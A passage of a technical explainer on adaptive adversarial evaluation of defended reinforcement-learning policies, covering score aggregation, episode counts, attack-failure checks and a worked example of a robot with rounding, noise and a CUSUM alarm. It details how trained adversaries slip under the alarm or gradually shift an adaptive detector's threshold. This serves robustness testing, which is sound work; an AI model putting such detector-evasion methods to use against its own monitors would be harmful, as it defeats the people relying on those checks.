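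$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}R_{(i)}$$

Suppose each of three agents faces 100 attackers. Agent A earns 4,000 against 95 of them and 200 against the other five. Agent B earns 3,000 against all of them. Agent C earns 3,900 against 99 of them and 1,000 against the other one.

| Agent | Median | Mean | CVaR, worst 10% | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | **4,000** | 3,810 | 2,100 | 200 |
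| B | 3,000 | 3,000 | 3,000 | **3,000** |
| C | 3,900 | **3,871** | **3,610** | 1,000 |

A ranks first by the median, C by the mean and CVaR, and B by the minimum. Andam and colleagues found a similar case among five real agents attacked with 432 PA-AD attackers. Only one of the five never had a return close to zero, but an agent with catastrophic failures ranked above it by both the mean and the median. On Walker2d, Advis does better than SA-Reg if α is at most 0.02, which corresponds to about the worst 47 of 2,328 attackers, and SA-Reg does better for larger values.

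An attacker who knows the defense would run the strongest attack available, not a random one from the grid, so the minimum is the score an adaptive evaluation is meant to measure. CVaR is useful because a single lucky score affects it less, but it depends on which attackers the evaluator includes. If the evaluator adds 100 badly trained attackers that each leave agent A with a score of 4,000, the worst 5% grows from five attackers to ten, and CVaR rises from 200 to 2,100 even though the agent hasn't changed. CVaR values from papers with different grids are therefore not comparable, and a defender could raise CVaR, but not the minimum, by adding useless attackers.

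The evaluator must also summarize each attacker's returns over episodes before summarizing over attackers. Andam and colleagues report the interquartile mean, which drops the lowest and highest quarters of the episodes and averages the rest. This makes scores more stable, but it can hide failures. For example, if an attack makes a robot fall in 200 of 1,000 episodes, and the robot earns a return of 0 in those and 5,000 in the rest, the mean is 4,000 but the interquartile mean is 5,000. For a robot that must not fall, the evaluator should also report the share of episodes that end in a fall.

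### How many episodes per attacker?

Even a fixed agent under a fixed attacker earns different returns from one episode to the next, because the starting position and other random events vary. An average over a few episodes therefore has a sampling error. Suppose the returns have a standard deviation σ of 600, and an evaluator wants to tell apart two attackers whose true average returns differ by Δ = 100. The usual standard is a 5% risk of seeing a difference where there is none and an 80% chance of detecting a real one, and the number of episodes for each attacker is

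$$n=\frac{2\sigma^2(1.96+0.84)^2}{\Delta^2}=\frac{2\cdot 600^2\cdot 7.84}{100^2}\approx 565$$

The factor 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and 0.84 from the 80% chance. With 50 episodes per attacker, the evaluator can reliably detect only differences of about 340 points or more. With the 1,000 episodes that Andam and colleagues ran, the smallest difference it can reliably detect is about 75 points at the same standard deviation, and about 250 if the standard deviation is 2,000, as it was for some agents on Walker2d.

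Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018) explain this kind of calculation for reinforcement learning in *How Many Random Seeds?* and warn that it becomes inaccurate when the data violate the assumptions of the statistical test. Returns under attack often violate them, for example when a robot either falls early or finishes the course, and the formula is then only a rough guide.

The 565 episodes can show that one trained attacker is stronger than another, but not that its settings are better, because the same settings produce a different attacker in each training run. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017) split ten HalfCheetah training runs, which differed only in their random seeds, into two groups of five. The groups' average learning curves differed significantly (p = 0.0016), as if they came from two different algorithms. When comparing settings, *n* is therefore the number of training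 runs. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that in reinforcement learning for the later training of language models, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points between runs, confirming a 5-point gain takes 16 runs per setting and confirming a 2-point gain takes about 99. An evaluator can avoid most of these runs, because the aim is to find one strong attacker, whether its settings or its seed made it strong.

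### The lowest score is partly luck

Taking the lowest of many noisy scores also biases the result downward, because it favors attackers that had lucky episodes. Suppose 432 attackers are all equally strong and each runs for 50 episodes, again with a standard deviation of 600. Each average then has a standard error of 600/√50 ≈ 85 points. The lowest of the 432 averages lies about three standard errors below the true value, so the reported minimum is about 250 points too low.

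The size of this error depends on both the number of attackers and the number of episodes:

| Equally strong attackers | Error with 50 episodes each | Error with 1,000 episodes each |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 173 | 39 |
| 216 | 235 | 53 |
| 432 | 254 | 57 |
| 2,328 | 295 | 66 |

A larger search therefore makes the agent look weaker even if the additional attackers are no better. Running the winning attacker again on fresh episodes and reporting only the new average corrects this. The episodes need new random seeds, because with the old ones the simulator may repeat the same lucky starts. The strongest attacker may not have ranked first in the search, so it makes sense to rerun the best ten or so. Running 432 attackers for 50 episodes each and the best ten for another 1,000 each takes 31,600 episodes, compared with 432,000 if all of them run for 1,000.

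If attackers differ in strength, the error is smaller than the table suggests, because fewer of them could plausibly produce the lowest score. But it can still distort comparisons, since it lowers the scores of noisier agents more. On Walker2d, SA-Reg's worst return was 401 with a standard deviation of about 2,100, and Radial's was 543 with a standard deviation of about 660. If all 2,328 attackers were equally strong, and the published scores were ordinary means, luck alone would lower SA-Reg's score by about 230 points and Radial's by about 70, which could account for the whole gap between them. Andam and colleagues don't describe a rerun on fresh episodes.

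Selecting the most robust of many agents pushes scores up. For each method, Andam and colleagues trained agents with many settings, discarded the weak ones after a short test against 20 random attackers, ran the full attack on the rest and reported the most robust. That agent may have come out ahead partly because the attackers trained against it happened to train badly. Training new attackers against the chosen agent would remove this advantage.

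### Grid search, random search and cost

The full set of attackers took 1,382 CPU-hours per agent, or about 8,300 per robot across the six methods. On a machine with 64 processor cores, that is almost a day per agent. These figures exclude the search for the agents' own training settings and the attacks used in that search. Training an agent took one to five hours.

Random search, which draws each hyperparameter at random from a range, could take less computation than trying every combination in a grid. Andam and colleagues compared the two by attacking PA-ATLA agents with Robust Sarsa, using 7, 14, 28 and 56 random settings. None of the random searches found a stronger attacker than the grid did, but the larger ones came close. The researchers prefer the grid because it is reproducible and adds no further randomness to the results.

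If an evaluator draws *n* settings at random, the chance that at least one is among the strongest fraction *q* of all settings is 1 − (1 − *q*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

| Random settings | Chance of one in the top 5% | Chance of one in the top 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 30% | 7% |
| 28 | 76% | 25% |
| 56 | 94% | 43% |
| 216 | over 99% | 89% |
| 300 | over 99% | 95% |

Trying about 60 random attacker settings gives a 95% chance of finding one in the top 5%, and about 300 gives the same chance of finding one in the top 1%. Sixty attackers give nearly the same score as 2,000 when many settings work almost equally well, but they will probably miss the successful attacks if only two or three settings in 432 break the agent. Evaluators can check whether they have tried enough attackers by tracking the agent's lowest score as the search grows. If it still drops substantially between 100 and 200 attackers,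 the search was too small.

This calculation covers only the ranges the evaluator chose. All SA-RL and PA-AD attackers in the grid trained for two million steps, so the test gives little evidence about what longer training would find. An evaluator who had replaced the original Go attacker's long run with many short ones might never have got past its long plateau. Part of the budget should therefore go to training the most promising attackers for longer.

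Two other recent benchmarks also report large numbers, but these are not comparable with the 2,328. In *RobustRLlib*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested 17 training methods, including ATLA, in 273 configurations that cover many kinds of disturbance, including altered observations, changed physics and delayed actions. They found that the kind of disturbance a method was designed for didn't reliably predict where it would do well.

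Mohan, Kriegl and Schön (2026) tested 192 combinations of attacks and defenses in *RoAd-RL*. They report conditional value at risk (CVaR), but compute it over episodes, so it describes an agent's worst episodes under one attack, not its performance against the worst attackers. All their attacks use the policy's gradient, and their code gives each attack access to the policy but not to the defense in front of it. Averaging the last three observations was a consistently strong defense in these tests, but none of them included an attacker who knows about the averaging and repeats the same false reading until the average moves.

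## How is an adaptive evaluation of a defended policy carried out?

Training thousands of attackers helps little if they all attack the policy without its defense, or if their objective has little to do with the return. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) collected the errors they had seen in tests of classifier defenses into a checklist. They warn against following it mechanically, because a useless defense could pass every item, while the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues, one of the strongest defenses they knew, fails at least one.

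A walking robot earns 3 points per step, or 3,000 in an episode of 1,000 steps. Its designer adds three defenses:

- The robot rounds every sensor reading to the nearest 0.1.
- An alarm predicts each rounded reading from the earlier ones and scores the error. A CUSUM rule adds up the excess of each score over 0.5. If the total passes 3, the robot crouches for the rest of the episode and earns 1 point per step.
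- The robot adds random noise to every torque.

### Threat model, components and objective

The evaluator first states what the attacker wants, knows and may change. Here the attacker wants a low return and may change each reading by up to 0.05 per step before the rounding. It knows the true state, the policy's weights, the rounding, the alarm rule and the noise distribution, but not the noise values the robot will draw. Carlini and colleagues allow a defender to keep a secret only if it is easy to replace and an attacker can't work it out by querying the system. Fresh noise meets both conditions, but the alarm's threshold doesn't, because an attacker could find it by increasing the perturbations until the robot crouches.

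The threat model shouldn't depend on the attacker having little computing time. Carlini and colleagues see few realistic cases in which an attacker can compute 100 gradient steps but not 1,000. Later evaluators must also stay within the defense's stated limit on the size of changes. An attack that needs changes of 0.2 may reveal a practical problem, but it doesn't refute a claim of robustness to changes of up to 0.05.

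Next, the evaluator lists every component that blocks or distorts gradients:

| Component | Effect on a gradient attack | Remedy | What the attacker must track |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rounding | The gradient is zero | BPDA, or a search over neighboring rounded values | Nothing |
| Torque noise | Each gradient reflects one draw | EOT | Nothing |
| Alarm | No effect until the total passes 3 | Training on complete episodes | The running total and recent readings |
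| Crouching | The readings stop mattering | Training on complete episodes | Whether the robot is crouching |

Part of this search can be automatic. Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, developed six indicators that detect why a gradient attack on a classifier fails. One checks whether the gradient is zero or its computation returns an error. Another measures how erratic the loss *L* is around an input *x*:

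$$V(x)=\min\Big(1,\;\frac{1}{100}\sum_{i=1}^{100}\Big|\frac{L(x)-L(x_i)}{L(x)}\Big|\Big)$$

The *x<sub>i</sub>* are random points within 0.001 of *x*. A value of 10% or more suggests that the attacker should average gradients. Pintor and colleagues ran both tests on ten images before starting the attack and reported a problem if even one result was positive.

For a policy, the evaluator should take observations from different phases of an episode. With the action-difference objective, *L* is zero at the true observation and the ratio is undefined, so the minimum-Q objective is a better choice of loss. On the robot, the zero-gradient test detects the rounding, and the second test detects the torque noise if every evaluation uses a new draw. Neither test detects the alarm, which depends on evidence from many steps.

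The evaluator then writes the attacker's objective for the whole system:

$$\min_\nu\;\mathbb E\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{1000} r_t\Big],\qquad a_t=\begin{cases}\pi(\mathrm{round}(\hat s_t))+\omega_t & \text{if no alarm so far}\\ \text{crouch} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here ω<sub>t</sub> is the torque noise and *ŝ<sub>t</sub>* stays within 0.05 of the true readings. The objective needs no separate term for the alarm, because crouching already changes the return. It is also consistent in the sense of *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, meaning that a better value always means a stronger attack. Many one-step objectives fail this condition even with a perfect optimizer.

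### From single components to the complete robot

Attacking each component alone shows which ones provide protection and whether the attack on each works. In the invented results below, the third column shows results under an attack computed for the undefended policy, and the fourth shows results under the strongest attack adapted to each version of the robot.

| Version of the robot | No attack | Defense-unaware attack | Strongest adapted attack |
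|---|---|---|---|
| Policy alone | 3,000 | 400 | 400 |
| With rounding | 2,950 | 2,300 | 450 |
| With torque noise | 2,850 | 600 | 420 |
| With alarm | 2,980 | 1,010 | 720 |
| With all three | 2,800 | 1,010 | 700 |

Rounding appears to be the best defense only when the attacker does not account for it. Of the three components, only the alarm helps much, and adding the other two does not improve the result. The attack that does not account for the defense triggers the alarm at the sixth step, so the robot earns 15 points from walking and 995 from crouching. A designer who ran only this test would report that the alarm caught every attack and that the robot never fell.

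Testing components individually can also simplify the final attack. One of the thirteen classifier defenses in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* computed four loss terms for each class, and its designers had tried and failed to attack all four together. Tramèr and colleagues found that only one term strongly influenced the class scores. They optimized that term alone, matched the scores to those of a natural image to pass the defense's detector, and reduced accuracy to 1%.

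When a defense has a random component, Carlini and colleagues recommend fixing the random numbers first. If the attack on the robot fails even with the same torque noise in every episode, the noise isn't the reason, and the attack probably has an error. Once the attack works, the evaluator gradually restores the randomness and expects the attack to become less successful. Carlini and colleagues also advise testing any new attack on a system known to be weak, so the robot's adversary should reduce the undefended policy's score to about 400 before anyone trusts its result on the full system.

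In the last attack, the evaluator trains an adversary on the complete closed loop, with the rounding, noise, alarm and crouching all active. The adversary receives the true readings, the alarm's running total, the recent readings the alarm uses, and whether the robot is crouching. Its reward is the negative of the robot's. The evaluator starts with an adversary that already defeats the policy without its defenses, then lowers the alarm's threshold to 3 in stages, much as the Go researchers gradually increased the victim's search. The trained adversary waits to attack until the running total has dropped and the robot is standing on one leg. The robot typically falls after about 230 steps, before the alarm goes off. The evaluator repeats the training with other hyperparameters and measures the strongest adversary again on new episodes.

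### Signs that an attack has failed

A high return under attack can mean that the policy is robust or that the attack is bad. Some results are impossible if the attack works, so the evaluator should check for them before trusting that return.

**The return rises with a larger budget.** Every perturbation of at most 0.05 is also allowed with a budget of 0.1, so the strongest attack can't get weaker. Trained adversaries can:

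| Budget | 0 | 0.025 | 0.05 | 0.1 | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First attempt | 2,800 | 1,600 | 700 | 1,010 | 1,010 |
| After correction | 2,800 | 1,600 | 700 | 310 | 40 |

The adversaries with larger budgets started training from scratch, and their random early perturbations set off the alarm immediately. Setting off the alarm gave them a fairly good result, so they never learned to attack without doing so. Starting from the adversary trained with a budget of 0.05 and widening the budget in stages corrects this problem. With a one-step attack, the cause may be a step size that doesn't fit the new budget.

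An attack should also never raise the return above the clean level, because the attacker could do better by leaving the readings unchanged. In Mohan and colleagues' tests with *RoAd-RL*, a PPO agent for the game LunarLander scored 28% to 47% above its clean level under three attacks, averaged over budgets up to 0.05. They attribute this to the agent being weak and benefiting from small disturbances. The higher scores also show that making the agent's usual action less likely was the wrong objective for attacking this agent.

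If an attack with an unlimited budget doesn't bring the return near its floor, the attack is probably flawed. An attacker without a limit can replace an image with one from another class, so Carlini and colleagues expect every such attack on a classifier to succeed. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* examines a defense with a claimed accuracy of nearly 40% when each pixel could change by 0.5, which is enough to turn any picture into uniform gray. A better attack reduced accuracy to 5% while changing each pixel by at most 0.031.

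For a policy, the evaluator first has to estimate the lowest return an attack could cause. One way is to train an agent that controls the robot's torques directly to minimize its return, with torques limited to the range that the policy produces. If this agent leaves the robot with 30 points and the unlimited attack leaves it with 1,010, the attack is probably stuck. However, a policy that ignores its observations, such as one that always moves forward in Freeway, will keep its return under any budget. To tell the two cases apart, the evaluator can feed the policy observations from random moments of other episodes. *RoAd-RL* also reports a PPO agent for a driving task that kept exactly its clean score under every attack and every defense, and the same test would help explain this result.

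A defense-aware attack should do at least as well as an unaware one, because an attacker who knows the defense can still run the unaware attack. Xiong and colleagues' adapted attacks should have included that option. Suppose the evaluator's first adapted attack on the robot heavily penalizes every increase in the alarm's total and leaves a return of 1,900, while the unaware attack leaves 1,010. The adapted attack is weaker, probably because its objective is badly weighted. The evaluator should search separately for attacks that avoid the alarm and attacks that trip it, and keep whichever is stronger.

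Carlini and colleagues take the strongest attack for each image, instead of the attack with the best average. For a policy, this is fair only if the choice depends on things the attacker can observe in time. The attacker can choose a different adversary for each starting position, but picking the worst result for each finished episode would rely on random events that hadn't happened when it had to choose. The evaluator should therefore run several new episodes from each starting position and compare the adversaries' average results.

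**Gradient-free search beats the gradient attack.** Carlini and colleagues treat this as strong evidence of hidden gradients, because the gradient attack has more information and should do better. They suggest a random search with at least 10,000 perturbations per input. For the rounded robot, the evaluator can instead try every rounded input within reach, as with Hopper. If the search finds a lower Q-value than BPDA in 40 of 100 sampled states, either the stand-in gradient is misdirecting the attack or the attack averages too few noise draws.

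Comparing a gradient-based attack with a gradient-free one can help show whether the policy's gradient is misleading, but only if both attacks have the same objective. SA-RL needs no gradient and often beats one-step gradient attacks, but it also accounts for later steps, so its success doesn't show that the gradient is bad. Randomized defenses can also defeat gradient-free searches, so a failed search is weak evidence of robustness.

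Similarly, an attack with several steps should do at least as well as one with a single step. On LunarLander, Mohan and colleagues found that the fast gradient sign method reduced a DQN agent's score to 79% of its clean level, while PGD reduced it only to 85%. They conclude that one step is enough to change the agent's decision. But their PGD takes ten steps of a tenth of the budget each, so it reaches the edge of the budget only if all ten point the same way. To find the cause, an evaluator can compare the value of the objective under each attack as well as the return. If PGD reaches a worse value than the single-step attack, the problem is the optimizer, but if it reaches a better value and the agent's return is still higher, the problem is the objective.

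The evaluator should double the number of gradient steps and check that the result hardly changes. Pintor and colleagues' indicator is triggered if more than 1% of the total improvement in the loss came in the last ten steps. For a trained adversary, the evaluator should also extend the training. If doubling it from two million to four million steps lowers the robot's return from 700 to 450, the first run was too short. If the return stays at 700, this is weaker evidence of convergence than it would be for PGD, because learned adversaries can stop improving for a long time and then find a new strategy.

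Two of Pintor and colleagues' indicators detect errors that these comparisons can miss. The first concerns attack programs that return the last perturbation they computed, even if an earlier one had succeeded. Pintor and colleagues found this error in the PGD code of four widely used libraries, and it affected 23% of the images for one defense and 33% for another. The final version of a trained adversary may likewise not be its strongest, so the evaluator should save copies during training and test them all. The other indicator counts attacks that succeed against a simplified copy of the system but fail against the real one. For a defense that compresses images, this happened with 78% of the images, and an attack that accounted for the compression reduced accuracy from 74% to 1%. On the robot, a perturbation that makes the bare policy stumble but only makes the defended robot crouch would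 count as such a failure.

Pintor and colleagues tested the indicators on six defenses whose original evaluations were known to be wrong, and on a seventh, a detector, to show that the indicators also work for detectors. The original evaluations of all seven triggered at least one indicator, and the corrected attacks reduced accuracy to between 0% and 9%. Two correctly evaluated models triggered none. The indicators therefore recognize known errors, but it is less clear how often they give false warnings. Six further models triggered the indicator for failed unlimited attacks, and Pintor and colleagues called the evaluations of these models unreliable without showing a stronger attack on any of them. They also say that passing every test doesn't rule out a stronger attack.

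### Attacks that no agent could withstand

A small change to a picture of a truck normally leaves the truck recognizable, so a perfect classifier could still label it correctly. Even the best policy may fail under attack, however, because false observations over many steps can hide information that any agent would need. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Schott, Gherbi et al., 2026) gives the example of a narrow bridge. An agent on open ground can lose nearly all its information and recover later, but the same attack on the bridge makes crossing practically impossible, however long the agent trains. A robust agent should take another route if there is one, but if there isn't, a low return is weak evidence that the agent lacks robustness.

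They limit the attacker according to what the best possible agent could still earn. An attack ν is α-reward-preserving for state *s* and action *a* if

$$Q^{\nu}(s,a)\;\ge\;Q^{\text{worst}}(s,a)+\alpha\,\big(Q^{\text{clean}}(s,a)-Q^{\text{worst}}(s,a)\big)$$

The *Q* values are the returns of the best agent against attack ν, the best agent against the strongest attack within the budget, and the best agent without an attack. If the best agents earn 3,000 without an attack and 600 against the strongest one, the best agent against an attack with α = 0.6 must be able to earn at least 2,040.

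Schott and colleagues use this limit for training. On HalfCheetah, agents trained with one fixed budget performed well mainly at that budget, while an agent trained with α = 0.6 performed better across a range of budgets and when it wasn't attacked. The main experiment used the same kind of one-step gradient attack in training and testing, so it doesn't show how the agent would perform against a learned adversary.

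After breaking the robot, the evaluator can also freeze the adversary and train a new agent against it, preferably one with memory. If the new agent earns 2,500, the task was solvable under this attack and the defended robot had a real weakness. If it earns 750, the budget may be too large for any agent, or the new agent's training may have failed. A high return doesn't prove that one agent could withstand every attack, as the example with four gaits showed.

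An evaluator shouldn't use Schott and colleagues' training program unchanged to test a defended policy. The program can't compute the best agent's return, so it estimates the return of a reference policy, which in one experiment is the attacked agent itself. In a test, that choice would weaken the attack wherever the agent recovers badly, hiding the weakness that the test should find. The reference must be a separately trained agent. Real attackers don't hold back to keep a task solvable, so an evaluation should report the return under the strongest attack alongside the separately trained agent's return.

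### Defenses that learn during the test

Some defenses change while the agent operates. They may update the policy, a detector or the weights of several policies. An attacker trained against the first version can then be out of date, or it can influence what the defense learns. Let θ<sub>n</sub> be everything the defense has learned before episode *n*, and let *U* be its update rule. Over *N* episodes, the attacker's problem is

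$$\min_\nu\;\sum_{n=1}^{N}J(\pi_{\theta_n},\nu),\qquad \theta_{n+1}=U(\theta_n,\text{episode }n)$$

so θ<sub>n</sub> is part of the memory *m* that the attacker has to track.

Suppose the robot's alarm resets its reference value after every ten episodes to 0.3 above their average score. Clean steps score 0.2, which gives the original value of 0.5. An attacker can send mild perturbations that score 0.45 for ten episodes. These scores are below the reference value, so the running total never rises, and the reference value moves to 0.75. Ten episodes at 0.7 and ten more at 0.95 then raise it in turn to 1.0 and 1.25. After these thirty episodes, the attacker can alter every step at full strength without triggering the alarm, because fully attacked steps score 1.1.

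Single-episode tests would miss this attack. The evaluator should measure the return in three ways: with learning switched off, with the defense reset before each episode, and with learning that continues over many episodes against one adversary. The adversary's training must include the defense's updates, and its reward must count the later episodes. Otherwise it won't learn to use thirty episodes for preparation. If continued learning gives a lower return than no learning, the defense would be safer without updates.

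The threat model should also state whether the agent receives true rewards after deployment, since many update rules depend on them. Havens et al. and Wang et al. both tested agents that kept learning, but neither trained an attacker to anticipate the updates, and no published test of a policy defense appears to have done so.

### Support in current tools

The *RoAd-RL* library by Mohan and colleagues makes it easy to combine an attack, a defense and an agent, and to test them at several budgets. At each step, the attack receives the observation, the policy and a record with the budget, step number and random seed. It does not receive the defense, which processes the altered observation afterwards.

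The library lets users write their own attacks, so an evaluator can work around this. The simplest way is probably to put the rounding and the alarm inside the policy object, use a BPDA stand-in for the backward pass, and run the test without a separate defense. The attacks would then receive gradients through the complete system. PGD calls the policy several times per step, and each call would advance the alarm's running total, so the program has to save the total before the search and restore it afterwards.

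The built-in attacks would still be weak, because none of them accounts for how a perturbation affects later steps. They are PGD, the fast gradient sign method, and a method that changes only the few most influential readings. Users can train an adversary elsewhere and load it as a new attack. Mohan and colleagues plan to add attacks that don't use the policy's gradient.

The advrl library by Andam and colleagues is closer to what the robot needs. It includes Robust Sarsa, SA-RL and PA-AD, and a single command trains and tests attackers against a saved agent. Andam and colleagues used it to test training methods, which add no component in front of the policy. To test the robot, an evaluator would have to build the rounding, the alarm and the crouching into the agent or the simulator, and give the adversary the alarm's running total. SA-RL could then train on the complete system, but PA-AD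 would also need BPDA and EOT. Neither library appears to include automatic checks like those of Pintor and colleagues, so users have to run them themselves.

### What others need in order to attack again

Carlini and colleagues ask for a defense's source code and the exact trained models behind its published results. They report that Athalye and colleagues spent five times as long rebuilding classifier defenses as attacking them. For the robot, the release would include the policy's weights, the alarm's prediction model, all thresholds, and the scaling of the readings, because a budget of 0.05 allows different changes to the readings before and after scaling. Carlini and colleagues also ask for a short command that runs the whole defense on one input, even if it is slow. For a policy, the command needs to run a complete episode, and the evaluator also needs a way to save and restore the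 defense's internal state. Software versions matter too, because Andam and colleagues found that older robust agents load only with their original code and a version of the robot simulator that nobody maintains anymore.

The report should describe the threat model and give the clean return, the return at several attack budgets and the share of episodes that end in a fall. If the defense includes an alarm, the report should also show how the false alarm rate and the clean return change with the alarm's threshold. Carlini and colleagues prefer a short table of different, carefully tuned attacks to a long table of similar ones. Results for all other attackers can go in a separate file, along with their hyperparameters and the ranges searched, which earlier policy evaluations often left out.

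The attackers' trained weights are also worth publishing. Another team can run them to check that it has rebuilt the robot correctly, then train them further. In Go, this took far less computation than starting again. A list of failed attacks, with the results of the checks, would help that team avoid repeating them. Carlini and colleagues estimated in 2019 that only one paper re-examined existing defenses for every ten that proposed new ones.
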